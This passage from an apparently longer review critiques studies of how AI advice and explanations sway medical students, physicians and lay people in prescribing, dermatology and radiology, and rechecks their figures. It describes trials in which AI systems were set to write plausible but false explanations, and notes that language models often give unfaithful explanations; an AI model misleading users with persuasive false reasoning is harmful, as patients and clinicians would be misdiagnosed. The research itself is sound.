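Over-trust also probably doesn't explain all of this. A student who knows only that the AI is more than 70% accurate can reasonably guess 80%. The instructions also promised to reveal the right answer after each question, so students could have revised that guess as they went. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) study this kind of uncertainty in its own right in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs, from before and after AI recommendations, from people who did not know the process behind the recommendations.

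Under the trust measure, a student who enters 100% for the recommended drug also counts as believing that the AI is never wrong, even if she only rounded up from 97%. To illustrate the measure, Khanna and colleagues describe someone who moves from 30% to 85% and say that this implies trust of about 85%, but their own formula gives 77%. Someone who trusted the AI at exactly 73% would have moved to 82%, so the shift in their example is much less excessive than it sounds.

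An explanation can also contain real information. If it mentions that a drug is unsafe for patients with kidney disease, and the student had forgotten this, she should change her mind more than the recommendation alone would justify, but the measure counts that change as over-trust.

The assumption that explanations seem equally good whether the advice is right or wrong needs more direct evidence. In the draft, Khanna and colleagues report that explanations for right and wrong advice did not differ significantly in richness of content. They contrast this with research by Graeber and colleagues on people advising each other, in which explanations helped the truth to spread because people gave richer reasons for right answers. But a knowledgeable reader can still judge one of two equally rich explanations to be worse. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists generally rated explanations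 of wrong advice much lower.

Khanna and colleagues also claim that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because the explanations increased the change in students' beliefs more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. That could happen without any loss of judgement, since most students already agreed with the AI when it was right and their beliefs had little room to change.

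### How strong the evidence is

The 3,855 answers make the experiment look larger than it is. Students gave 1,028 of them after seeing wrong advice, which is exactly four for each of the 257 students. They therefore all seem to have answered the same 15 questions, with the AI wrong on four. The loss of 4.9 points depends on the few explanations that GPT-4o wrote for those four questions. As in the puzzle experiment, the statistics overstate how certain the result is if they treat only the students as a sample.

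The public record of Khanna's trial registration, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (2025), lists as outcomes how far beliefs change, how accurate the final beliefs are, and how well students predict their own learning. None of these is split by whether the AI was right. The hypotheses also changed between versions of the paper. In the draft, the hypothesis is that the harm from explanations will exceed the benefit, which the results contradict. In the December version, the hypotheses cover only the direction of each effect. The hypothesis that probabilities would reduce the harm is missing from the draft's list, although the draft already includes the result that they did not. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right is an obvious thing to do, so its absence from the registered outcomes is little reason to doubt the main finding. The comparison of formats and the results for "humble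 experts" deserve more caution.

The draft's abstract gives different effects, a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, but these are probably wrong. They would produce an average gain of 1.9 points, while the draft reports 3.2, and its results table already has the later figures of 6.3 and 4.9. A regression in the December paper that allows for differences between students gives a gain of 6.0 points and a loss of 4.4, with a confidence interval for the loss of 0.3 to 8.6 points.

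Khanna and colleagues often call the participants physicians, though they were students answering exam questions. The researchers argue that busy doctors would be even more susceptible to explanations, but experience may protect doctors instead. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin disease in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did.

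### Whether the law requires explanations

Khanna and colleagues present their results as a challenge to regulators. They say the EU AI Act and US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidelines require explanations for high-risk AI, but neither contains a general rule that a system must show clinicians a reason for each recommendation.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A developer could try to meet the transparency duty with good documentation, but a regulator might still expect explanations if the output is hard to interpret without them. The article therefore gives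 developers a reason to provide explanations but does not clearly oblige them to.

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision, such as a patient, a right to an explanation, but it doesn't give that right to the clinician making the decision. The patient can ask the hospital to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes software for sorting emergency patients by urgency. Most software that suggests diagnoses or drugs would instead count as high-risk because it is a medical device, so it falls outside Article 86. EU data protection law has a similar gap. It entitles people to information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means, but in medicine a clinician usually makes the final decision.

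The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13, do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

In the United States, an explanation can help a developer avoid medical device regulation. Decision support software for clinicians does not count as a medical device if it meets several legal conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption. Developers can still sell software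 that fails the conditions, but they have to follow the rules for medical devices.

The US exemption assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The experiment bears directly on that assumption, because the students who saw a stated basis noticed errors less often. It does not show that a legal mandate is harming patients.

### Showing explanations selectively

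Khanna and colleagues propose showing an explanation only when the AI's confidence is high, or only to less competent clinicians, who could be identified by their past performance or qualifications. They estimate that the first rule would raise accuracy by 4.4 points and the second by 4.7, compared with 3.3 for always showing an explanation.

But the estimates for the selective rules count only the cases in which the system shows an explanation. It shows one in 52% of cases under the confidence rule and to half of the clinicians under the competence rule. The remaining cases gain nothing, so by these figures the average gain over all cases is about 2.3 points for either rule, which is less than the gain from always explaining.

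If the effects stay fixed, hiding explanations helps only in a group of cases where the advice is right less than 44% of the time (the break-even accuracy). The confidence rule does not find such a group, because the AI was right in 74.4% of cases above the threshold and about 72% below it, compared with 73.4% overall. The draft gives 91% accuracy for the 45% of cases above the threshold, but the AI would still be right in about 59% of the rest. A hospital that could pick out the cases where the AI is usually wrong might do better to hide the advice along with the explanations. Jabbour and colleagues tried this with respiratory failure, and clinicians then left more disease untreated than they had without AI.

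The competence rule has a similar problem. Khanna and colleagues list a net loss of 2.0 points from explanations for the most competent quarter of students, but their formula, applied to the effects in the same table, gives a gain of 0.4. Explanations therefore seem to have helped every quarter at least slightly, and withholding them from the better students would give up a small benefit. To apply the rule, a hospital would also have to track each clinician's accuracy, which the researchers acknowledge would require changes to privacy rules.

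The estimates in dollars are much less reliable than the estimates in points. The researchers assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, citing a study of US malpractice claims for the cost. They conclude that always explaining is worth $1.82 billion a year and the competence rule $2.59 billion. Multiplying their inputs gives about $182 billion for always explaining, a hundred times as much. Even with the multiplication corrected, the estimate would be unreliable, because it treats a one-point gain in probability as a one-point drop in the error rate and assumes that 500 million real decisions would turn out like 15 exam questions.

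A selective rule could still work if a system could detect when it was likely to be wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, cites research showing that modern neural networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers. It also cites a medical study in which confidence scores improved diagnosis, so even imperfect scores may be useful. In the paper's own data, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. Improving explanations may therefore be an alternative to showing fewer of them.

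Hiding explanations has drawbacks that a single session cannot measure. Clinicians might take a missing explanation as a sign that the recommendation is uncertain, which would be helpful if the sign was reliable and harmful if it was not. They might also learn less. *Critical Engagement* argues that clinicians can improve their practice by understanding how a model reached its recommendation and questioning it. This benefit depends on faithful explanations, which language models often do not give.

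Khanna and colleagues also want regulators to require randomised trials showing that explanations improve decisions in the settings where a system will be used. This proposal does not depend on their cost estimates. Such trials would have to report cases with wrong advice separately. Trials of accurate systems would also need to be large, because a system that is right 95% of the time gives wrong advice in only 50 of every 1,000 cases.

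## Deliberately false explanations given to novice students

In the prescribing experiment, GPT-4o happened to write the false explanations, and they covered only four questions. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately false explanations with 111 medical students who had finished their foundational courses but had not yet started their main clinical rotations. The researchers registered the trial in November 2025 and published it in *npj Digital Medicine*. They conclude that, for such beginners, the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit from correct ones.

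### Twenty-five questions and three groups

According to *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 37 students to each of three groups. All the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the United States. One group received no explanations, another received correct AI-generated explanations, and the third received misleading ones.

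The correct and misleading explanations were similar in length and format. The misleading ones were plausible, and many combined accurate premises with a wrong conclusion. In an invented example, a patient has anaemia, small red blood cells and very low iron stores, and the right answer is iron deficiency. A misleading explanation could accurately state that small red cells are typical of thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, then conclude that the patient has thalassaemia without mentioning the iron stores. In the chest X-ray experiment, the system similarly combined true observations with a bad inference when it wrongly diagnosed alveolar haemorrhage, but it did so without being asked to.

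Each misleading explanation promoted one particular wrong option. The table shows how often students in each group chose it.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 18–24% | 20–26% | 7–11% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the promoted option | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Promoted option as a share of all answers | 20% | 23% | 64% |
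| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The intervals and the fourth row are calculated from Solan's figures. The intervals treat the 925 answers in each group as independent, so they are probably too narrow if some students were much better or more easily persuaded than others. Even so, the gap between the misleading group and the other two is too large to be due to sampling chance. Solan also reports that the odds of a right answer with misleading explanations were about 0.36 times the odds with no explanation.

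### A group that was mostly guessing

Students without explanations got 79% of the questions wrong, so a ceiling effect, in which people already do so well that they have little room to improve, cannot be why correct explanations brought no gain.

Without explanations, students chose the right option 21% of the time and the wrong option that the false explanations promoted 20% of the time. Questions in the US examination usually have five options. If these did too, the students' results were almost exactly what blind guessing would produce, since it would pick each option 20% of the time.

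In the prescribing experiment, the explanations did the most damage to students who had started with the right answer. Most of Teng and colleagues' students seem not to have had the right answer to begin with, so the misleading explanations mainly redirected their guesses. The 12-point loss in accuracy also understates how persuasive the explanations were, because accuracy could not have fallen by more than 21 points, while the share of students choosing the promoted option rose by about 44 points.

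### Why correct explanations brought so little gain

Teng and colleagues call the difference between a large loss and an insignificant gain a "problematic asymmetry". The asymmetry is larger than it looks, and persuasion alone cannot easily explain it.

Suppose that students given a misleading explanation followed it in some share of cases and otherwise answered like the students who had no explanation. The fall in right answers from 21% to 9% implies that they followed it about 57% of the time, and the rise in choices of the promoted option from 20% to 64% implies about 55%. The two estimates are close, so this simple model fits the results well.

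If students had followed the correct explanations equally often, they would have answered 56% of questions correctly that way and guessed 21% of the remaining 44% correctly, for a total score of about 65%. They actually scored 23%, as if they had followed a correct explanation on only about one question in 40 and guessed on the rest.

Low statistical power doesn't explain the puzzle. The 95% interval for the gain from correct explanations, calculated by the same rough method as in the table, runs from about −2 to +6 points. The trial could therefore have missed a gain of a few points, but could hardly have missed a gain of 44 points.

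Students who were guessing could not tell which explanations were false, so they cannot have preferred the false ones for that reason. The two sets of explanations must have differed in some other way. Perhaps the correct ones taught the relevant medicine without pointing to an option, while the misleading ones argued for a specific answer. An accurate paragraph about how the body stores iron might leave a beginner unsure what to choose, whereas "this is thalassaemia" would not. The misleading explanations were also written to persuade, and the correct ones may not have been written with the same care. One of the published figures may also be wrong. The results come from an unedited early version of the article, which the journal released with a warning that it might contain errors.

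In another trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than students who worked without one. They also did better than the model alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes or added something of their own. The trial did not separate the effect of the model's answers from that of its explanations, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that correct AI guidance never helps students.

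The unexplained result strongly affects any practical conclusion. If it is taken at face value, correct explanations raise accuracy by 2 points and misleading ones lower it by 12, so explanations would raise average accuracy only if they were correct in more than about 86% of cases. If correct explanations had been as influential as the misleading ones, they would have raised accuracy by 44 points, and the break-even share would have been only about 21%.

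### The explanation and the answer it supports

An explanation with reasons for diagnosing thalassaemia also gives the student that diagnosis as the answer. Separating the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answer would require a group that received only the advice.

Solan says only that the comparison group received no explanation, but the results indicate that it received no AI answer either. If those students had seen the right answers, they would surely have scored more than 21%. If they had seen the promoted wrong answers, they would probably have chosen them more than 20% of the time, since even students further along in their training mostly followed wrong advice without an explanation in the prescribing experiment.

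The 12-point loss therefore combines the effect of the wrong answer with the effect of the argument for it. In the prescribing experiment, the wrong answer caused most of the harm, and the same could be true here. Two extra groups, one shown the right answers and one the wrong answers, both without explanations, would have separated the two effects and helped to explain why the correct explanations were so ineffective.

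The results for individual questions offer some indirect evidence that the argument mattered. On the questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of the students who read them chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of those who had no explanation. On the questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%. If students had deferred to whatever answer the AI named, the 82% and 42% should have been closer together. But the questions differed too, and beginners may find some wrong diagnoses easier to believe than others, whatever the explanation.

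### Confidence calibration

Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. A student who is 80% sure of each of 100 answers is well calibrated if about 80 of them are right. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* uses the term in the same way for models.

A three-point scale can show whether students are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, although it gives no percentages to check against results. Suppose two students each answer ten questions, get four right, and are confident about five answers and unsure about the other five.

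| Invented results | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 4 right, 1 wrong | 2 right, 3 wrong |
| Unsure answers | 0 right, 5 wrong | 2 right, 3 wrong |

Students A and B have the same accuracy and average confidence. But if each looks up the five answers they are unsure about, student A finds five of her six mistakes and student B finds only three. Student A can use her doubt to find her mistakes, while student B would do just as well checking answers at random. A doctor like student B would ask for help with the wrong patients.

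Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about half a point on the three-point scale, including on questions the students got wrong. Students given correct explanations were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while students given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both.

Teng and colleagues report this finding alongside the loss of accuracy, but both may have the same cause. If an explanation makes students more confident in whatever option it supports, a correct one raises confidence in right answers and a misleading one raises it in wrong answers. That would produce the pattern they found, even if the false explanations did no separate damage to students' ability to judge themselves. The comparison is also imprecise, because the misleading group gave only about 83 right answers, or roughly two per student. The researchers are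 suitably cautious in saying that this group "showed no evidence" of calibration.

The correct explanations raised students' confidence almost as much as the misleading ones did, but they raised accuracy by only two points, so the students had little reason to be more confident. Students who received no explanations had low confidence, which was appropriate because they were guessing.

Radiology residents showed a similar pattern in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. They graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is, and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their grade in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, and their confidence rose much more often than it fell. No group reassessed the images without AI, so the second look may have caused part of the increase.

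### What the trial implies for teaching

Teng and colleagues want medical schools to teach students to appraise AI output critically. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite the trial to support a broader argument about how AI can harm clinical training. They also cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical graduates in training used AI tools, for purposes such as clinical decisions and research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

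Their main concern is "misclassification", by which they mean using AI in a way that does not suit the learner's existing knowledge of the task. One possible harm is "mis-skilling", in which a learner absorbs wrong clinical ideas from an AI system and mistakes them for knowledge. They regard mis-skilling as dangerous because the student does not notice a gap in her knowledge, whereas assessments reveal a skill that has faded from disuse. She may also find it harder to replace the false idea than to learn the right one from scratch.

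Teng and colleagues' trial shows that students deferred to false explanations, but not that they remembered them, because the reported results concern answers students gave with the explanations available. Tsim and colleagues therefore claim too much when they list the trial as direct randomised evidence of mis-skilling. To test for mis-skilling, the researchers would have had to bring the students back later and give them similar questions without explanations. The architecture experiment did include a test without AI, but it found only weak evidence of lasting harm.

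Tsim and colleagues propose that students learn to sort tasks by how much they already know. A second-year student on her first day of emergency medicine should work out the possible causes of a patient's chest pain with a human expert and without AI. A doctor near the end of specialist training, who has seen hundreds of such patients, can safely use AI for the same task. The trial partly supports this distinction, because a student who is guessing cannot check what she reads. But elsewhere in the paper, a first-week student uses AI to produce an initial list of diagnoses for an unfamiliar case, and the paper cites the same trial in support. This leaves it unclear whether a complete beginner should use AI for such tasks. The proposal is untested, although the paper makes predictions that others could check.

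To sort tasks well, students must judge their own knowledge, and beginners are often bad at this. In one study that Tsim and colleagues cite, at least 95% of 157 first-year students overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. Tsim and colleagues therefore say that teachers should correct students' self-assessments. They also warn that a supervisor cannot tell by watching whether a student is evaluating an AI's output or just reading it, so teachers need to question students about their reasoning.

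A brief on-screen warning is much easier to provide than such supervision, but it may do little. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such a warning changes how medical students take the system's advice and, as its title states, concludes that the warnings fail. Other teachers are trying practice with AI instead. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built exercise.

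Longer training does not fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, and about 70% did so. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT suggestions available to some of the physicians, and this group did significantly worse. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

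## Skin disease: lay people and primary care physicians

An experienced doctor may be able to check an AI's explanation against what she knows, which a student who is guessing can't do. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave AI advice on photographs of skin to 623 lay people and, in a separate experiment, to 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department. The preprint contains the detailed results.

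### Moles for the public, rashes for the doctors

Each lay person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). The photographs came from a pool of 82, split evenly between melanomas and moles and between light and dark skin. Participants first read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for spotting melanoma from features such as asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour. The AI was right on ten of the 12 photographs.

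The physicians had a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed their three most likely diagnoses in order, without a list of options. Ten of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself), Lyme disease (an infection spread by ticks) and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer that can look like eczema). The other two came from a further 30 conditions. The researchers selected the photographs so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. In testing, it had recognised the four main diseases only 47.8% of the time on average, so a clinic using this system should expect smaller gains. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students.

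Participants in both experiments saw one of four displays:

- **Advice only.** The AI's diagnosis and its confidence.
- **Heat map.** The same, with a Grad-CAM map over the photograph.
- **Similar images.** The same, with three look-alike photographs from the training data. All three carried the diagnosis that the AI had proposed, so a mole wrongly called melanoma came with three pictures labelled melanoma.
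- **Written explanation.** The same, with a few bullet points from GPT-4V, an image-reading language model from OpenAI. The researchers' own classifier chose the diagnosis, and they instructed GPT-4V to explain it, right or wrong.

Participants also worked in one of two orders. Some gave their own answer first, then saw the AI and answered again. Others saw the AI from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the AI hidden. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the eight combinations, with an average of 78 lay people and 19 physicians in each.

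### What the 13% and 21% are measured against

Among lay people who answered alone first, the AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. They would have scored 83.3% by accepting all of its suggestions. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, with accuracy on harmless moles rising by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which was not significant.

The table shows how far accuracy moved, in percentage points, from the lay people's own unaided answers.

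| Lay people | Advice only | Heat map | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right, "about 13%", and the largest loss when it was wrong, "about 21%". Both figures measure the change from how people did before they saw the AI, so they include the effect of the advice itself. People who saw the advice alone gained 8.6 points when it was right and lost 14.6 when it was wrong. The written explanation accounts for the remaining 4.8 points of the gain and 6.5 points of the loss, or about a third of each.

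Neither difference is significant on its own (p = 0.18 for the gain and p = 0.11 for the loss). With two wrong suggestions per person, the extra loss comes to about ten answers out of 156. Combining the two differences gives stronger evidence. The gap between how people did with right advice and with wrong advice was 11.3 points wider with written explanations than with advice alone (p = 0.032). Xu and colleagues give this figure as 4.8 points in their main text, which matches the difference in gains alone. A wider gap would be expected if the explanations made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

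If those two effects stay fixed, written explanations raise lay people's average accuracy when the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases. This threshold is between the 44% from the prescribing experiment and the 90% from the chest X-ray experiment. This AI's accuracy was well above the threshold, so written explanations gave the highest average accuracy of the four displays, though their lead over advice alone was not significant (p = 0.10). A missed melanoma and a needless visit to the doctor count equally in this average.

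In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the published study, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, says that the model hurts performance more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. That is true for each photograph, under every display. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

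### Vague explanations

Zewe also reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. For the preprint, three dermatologists scored every explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and for informativeness, and the researchers labelled those averaging below 3 on either scale "low quality". When the AI was right but the explanation was of low quality, lay people gained about 11 points more from written explanations than from heat maps, and about 9 points more than from similar images. Both differences were significant. When the AI was right and the explanation was of high quality, all three types of explanation helped about equally.

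This suggests that people forgive a poor text more readily than a poor heat map, as participants in the chest X-ray experiment also seemed to. Finding out whether they prefer a vague text to a precise one requires comparing written explanations with each other. The coefficients in the researchers' regression imply that, when the AI was right, lay people gained roughly 10 points more from low-quality texts than from high-quality ones. When the AI was wrong, the quality of the text made almost no difference.

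This surprising result deserves some caution. A low-quality explanation could be false rather than vague, and the dermatologists' agreement with each other was only fair to moderate. Each text was also written for a particular photograph. If GPT-4V wrote its worst texts for photographs that lay people found difficult, people had more to gain from correct advice on those photographs, whatever the text said. Showing different people a vague and a precise text for the same photograph would show whether vagueness explains the result.

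A vague statement could still persuade because the reader can usually find something in the picture to fit it. In one example, the AI called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Few moles are perfectly symmetrical, so anyone who looks for a mismatch will probably see one. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented signs that were absent, and more often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to make out.

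The tutorial may have added to the effect. It had just taught participants that asymmetry and irregular borders are warning signs, and the researchers had told GPT-4V to follow the same ABCDE rule and list only criteria it was certain of. The explanations therefore seemed to apply the test participants had been taught, without hedging. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have made the tone more confident. A cautious tone might not have helped much, though, because the hedged sentences in the chest X-ray experiment still seemed persuasive.

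When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy, compared with the other displays (p < 0.001). People whose confidence is a less reliable guide to their accuracy are less likely to notice that they should ask a doctor.

### Two descriptions of the physicians

Without AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time and included it among their three diagnoses 16.1% of the time. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The next table shows the gains for each display, adjusted for the physicians' backgrounds.

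| Physicians | Advice only | Heat map | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis listed first | +25.8 | +21.6 | +21.0 | +17.7 |
| Right diagnosis among the three | +45.0 | +48.8 | +43.8 | +36.9 |

Accounts of the study emphasize different results for these doctors. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues call them resilient and say that they benefited "irrespective of AI accuracy", while Zewe writes that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The preprint contains both results, and they are compatible. The physicians were resilient when the AI got a photograph wrong, and they did best with the prediction alone on average, across right and wrong advice. Columbia DBMI, also describing the published version, says that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. The preprint and the published version appear to share their main findings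 but differ in emphasis.

Both descriptions slightly overstate the results. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy stayed about the same rather than improving. The bare prediction did best only on the diagnosis they listed first. When all three diagnoses were counted, heat maps did slightly better. Even on the first diagnosis, the bare prediction's 8.1-point lead over written explanations was not statistically significant (p above 0.2). The experiment shows that none of the explanations clearly helped the physicians, but not that explanations harmed them.

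The shortfall with written explanations came from cases where the AI was right. In those cases, the physicians gained 10 points less than with the advice alone (p = 0.11). If this effect is real, it looks like the XAI halo effect. A doctor may reject a correct diagnosis of Lyme disease because the explanation for it is weak.

Written explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians. The physicians' confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). This would be valuable if a larger study confirmed it.

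### How much the physicians could have lost

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points under any display, while lay people's accuracy fell by 15 to 21 points. This difference is less informative than it looks because the physicians had so few correct answers to begin with that their accuracy had little room to fall.

Lay people's accuracy started at about 70%. If they did about as well on the photographs that the AI got wrong, they lost roughly a fifth of their right answers when they saw the advice alone, and 30% when it came with a written explanation. If the physicians had lost the same shares, their accuracy would have fallen from 11.5% by 2.4 points with the advice alone and 3.5 points with the explanation. Each group of physicians gave only about 50 answers to photographs with wrong advice, so this would have been a difference of one or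 two answers, which the experiment could not have detected.

Measuring accuracy also misses much of the deference to the AI. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a rash anyway but copies the AI's wrong diagnosis instead, accuracy doesn't change. A better measure would be how often physicians replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. Teng and colleagues' trial included a similar measure.

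The physicians also rejected much of the AI's correct advice. With AI, they listed the correct diagnosis first about 33% of the time, although the AI was right on roughly 80% of the photographs. Even if they were never right when the AI was wrong, they listed its diagnosis first in at most 41% of the cases it got right. Doctors who reject most suggestions will seldom be misled by bad ones, but that doesn't mean they can tell good suggestions from bad. Many seem to have added the AI's diagnosis in second or third place, where it could raise their score without displacing their own first choice. This would explain why the gain was twice as large when all three diagnoses counted.

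### Seeing the AI first

According to the abstract, showing the AI's suggestions first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The results in the preprint are weaker than this claim. Final accuracy over all photographs differed between the two orders by only 0.5 points for lay people (p = 0.65) and 2 points for physicians (p = 0.57).

Xu told Columbia DBMI that written explanations presented first produced "particularly strong deference" in physicians. This claim is based on the share of "deferential" participants, whom Xu and colleagues define as those who answered incorrectly on every photograph that came with wrong advice. Among lay people, this share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant for any display (p from 0.067 to 0.170). Among physicians who saw written explanations, it was 19 points higher,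 or about four people in a group of 19. The paper's supplement reports no significant difference between the two orders for physicians under any display.

Xu and colleagues call their findings clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The recommendation is sensible, and by these figures it does not reduce accuracy, but the evidence for it is not clear, and earlier experiments on diagnosis conflict over which order is better. Deciding on every case twice also takes clinicians longer.

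### Whether expertise protects

Xu attributes the contrast between the groups to how people use an explanation. Physicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the explanation against their own knowledge, while lay people may form an opinion from the explanation itself. This is plausible and fits the pattern among medical students, many of whom would still be acquiring that knowledge, but the lay people and the physicians differed in much more than expertise.

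The lay people and the physicians judged different diseases, with advice from different classifiers. GPT-4V wrote for "a lay person" in one experiment and for a medical reader in the other. Most importantly, the lay people chose between two options, while the physicians had to name a disease unprompted. Lutton (2026), a news report on a separate trial in *JAMA Dermatology*, says that people asked to identify skin conditions from photographs were right 7.9% of the time without AI and 22.8% with it, while panels of dermatologists were right 36.2% of the time on the same images. This suggests that lay people given an open question would have as little accuracy to lose as the physicians had.

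The fairest comparison is between the physicians and the medical students, who did the same task. After adjustment for differences such as age and experience, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005). These two results are the study's best evidence that expertise protects against deferring to the AI.

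The definition of deference also captures lack of skill. Participants counted as deferential unless they got at least one photograph right that the AI had got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph, would get two such photographs wrong 78% of the time and so count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would count as deferential a quarter of the time. More knowledgeable participants may therefore have seemed less deferential simply because they knew more of the answers.

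The same problem affects another of the study's conclusions, that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. Deferential lay people had scored 65.8% before they saw the AI, and the others had scored 72.5%, but some of that gap follows from how the study defines deference. Another result depends less on the definition. Physicians and students who correctly answered more of three short trick questions were less often deferential, even after adjustment for their knowledge of skin disease. One question was how long a patch of mould that doubles every day takes to cover half a loaf if it covers the whole loaf in 40 days (the answer is 39). A habit of checking answers that come too easily may therefore protect people, in addition to medical knowledge.

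Some participants in the physician group may also not have been physicians. The researchers recruited them online and through clinical networks, and the regression tables for this group include an age category of under 18, so at least one participant must have entered the wrong age or not been a physician. In groups of 19, a few such people could shift the results noticeably.

Other experiments do not settle the matter. In the prescribing experiment, wrong advice reduced the strongest students' accuracy the most. The effect of explanations varied even among specialists. Of the 76 dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 34 were more accurate with explanations than with the advice alone, 20 were less accurate and 22 did not change.

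A direct test would give physicians and lay people the same melanoma photographs, advice and written explanations. Physicians would probably judge most of the photographs correctly on their own, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy considerably. If it still lowered their accuracy much less than that of lay people, and physicians accepted correct advice at least as often, expertise would be the likely reason.

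## Specialist image readers: four experiments that disagree

The dermatology experiment tested primary care physicians on diagnosing skin diseases, which is usually a specialist's job, so it is weak evidence about doctors who read the same kind of image every day. A breast radiologist can usually tell whether a heat map has marked a tumour or ordinary tissue, and should be able to use that knowledge to catch an AI's mistakes. Four experiments, mostly with radiologists, gave different results on whether explanations help.

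The two most recent experiments are encouraging. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* that heat maps halved the rate at which breast radiologists followed wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. Spitzer also led the experiment on architectural styles.

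Two earlier experiments were more worrying. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues showed physicians chest X-rays on which a simulated AI had drawn a box around the suspicious area. The boxes led physicians to accept the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, according to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a release from the radiological society that published the study. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, found that clinicians became about 7 percentage points less accurate when the AI also showed where it had located a breast tumour.

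| | Pesapane and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues | Prinster and colleagues | Rezaeian and colleagues |
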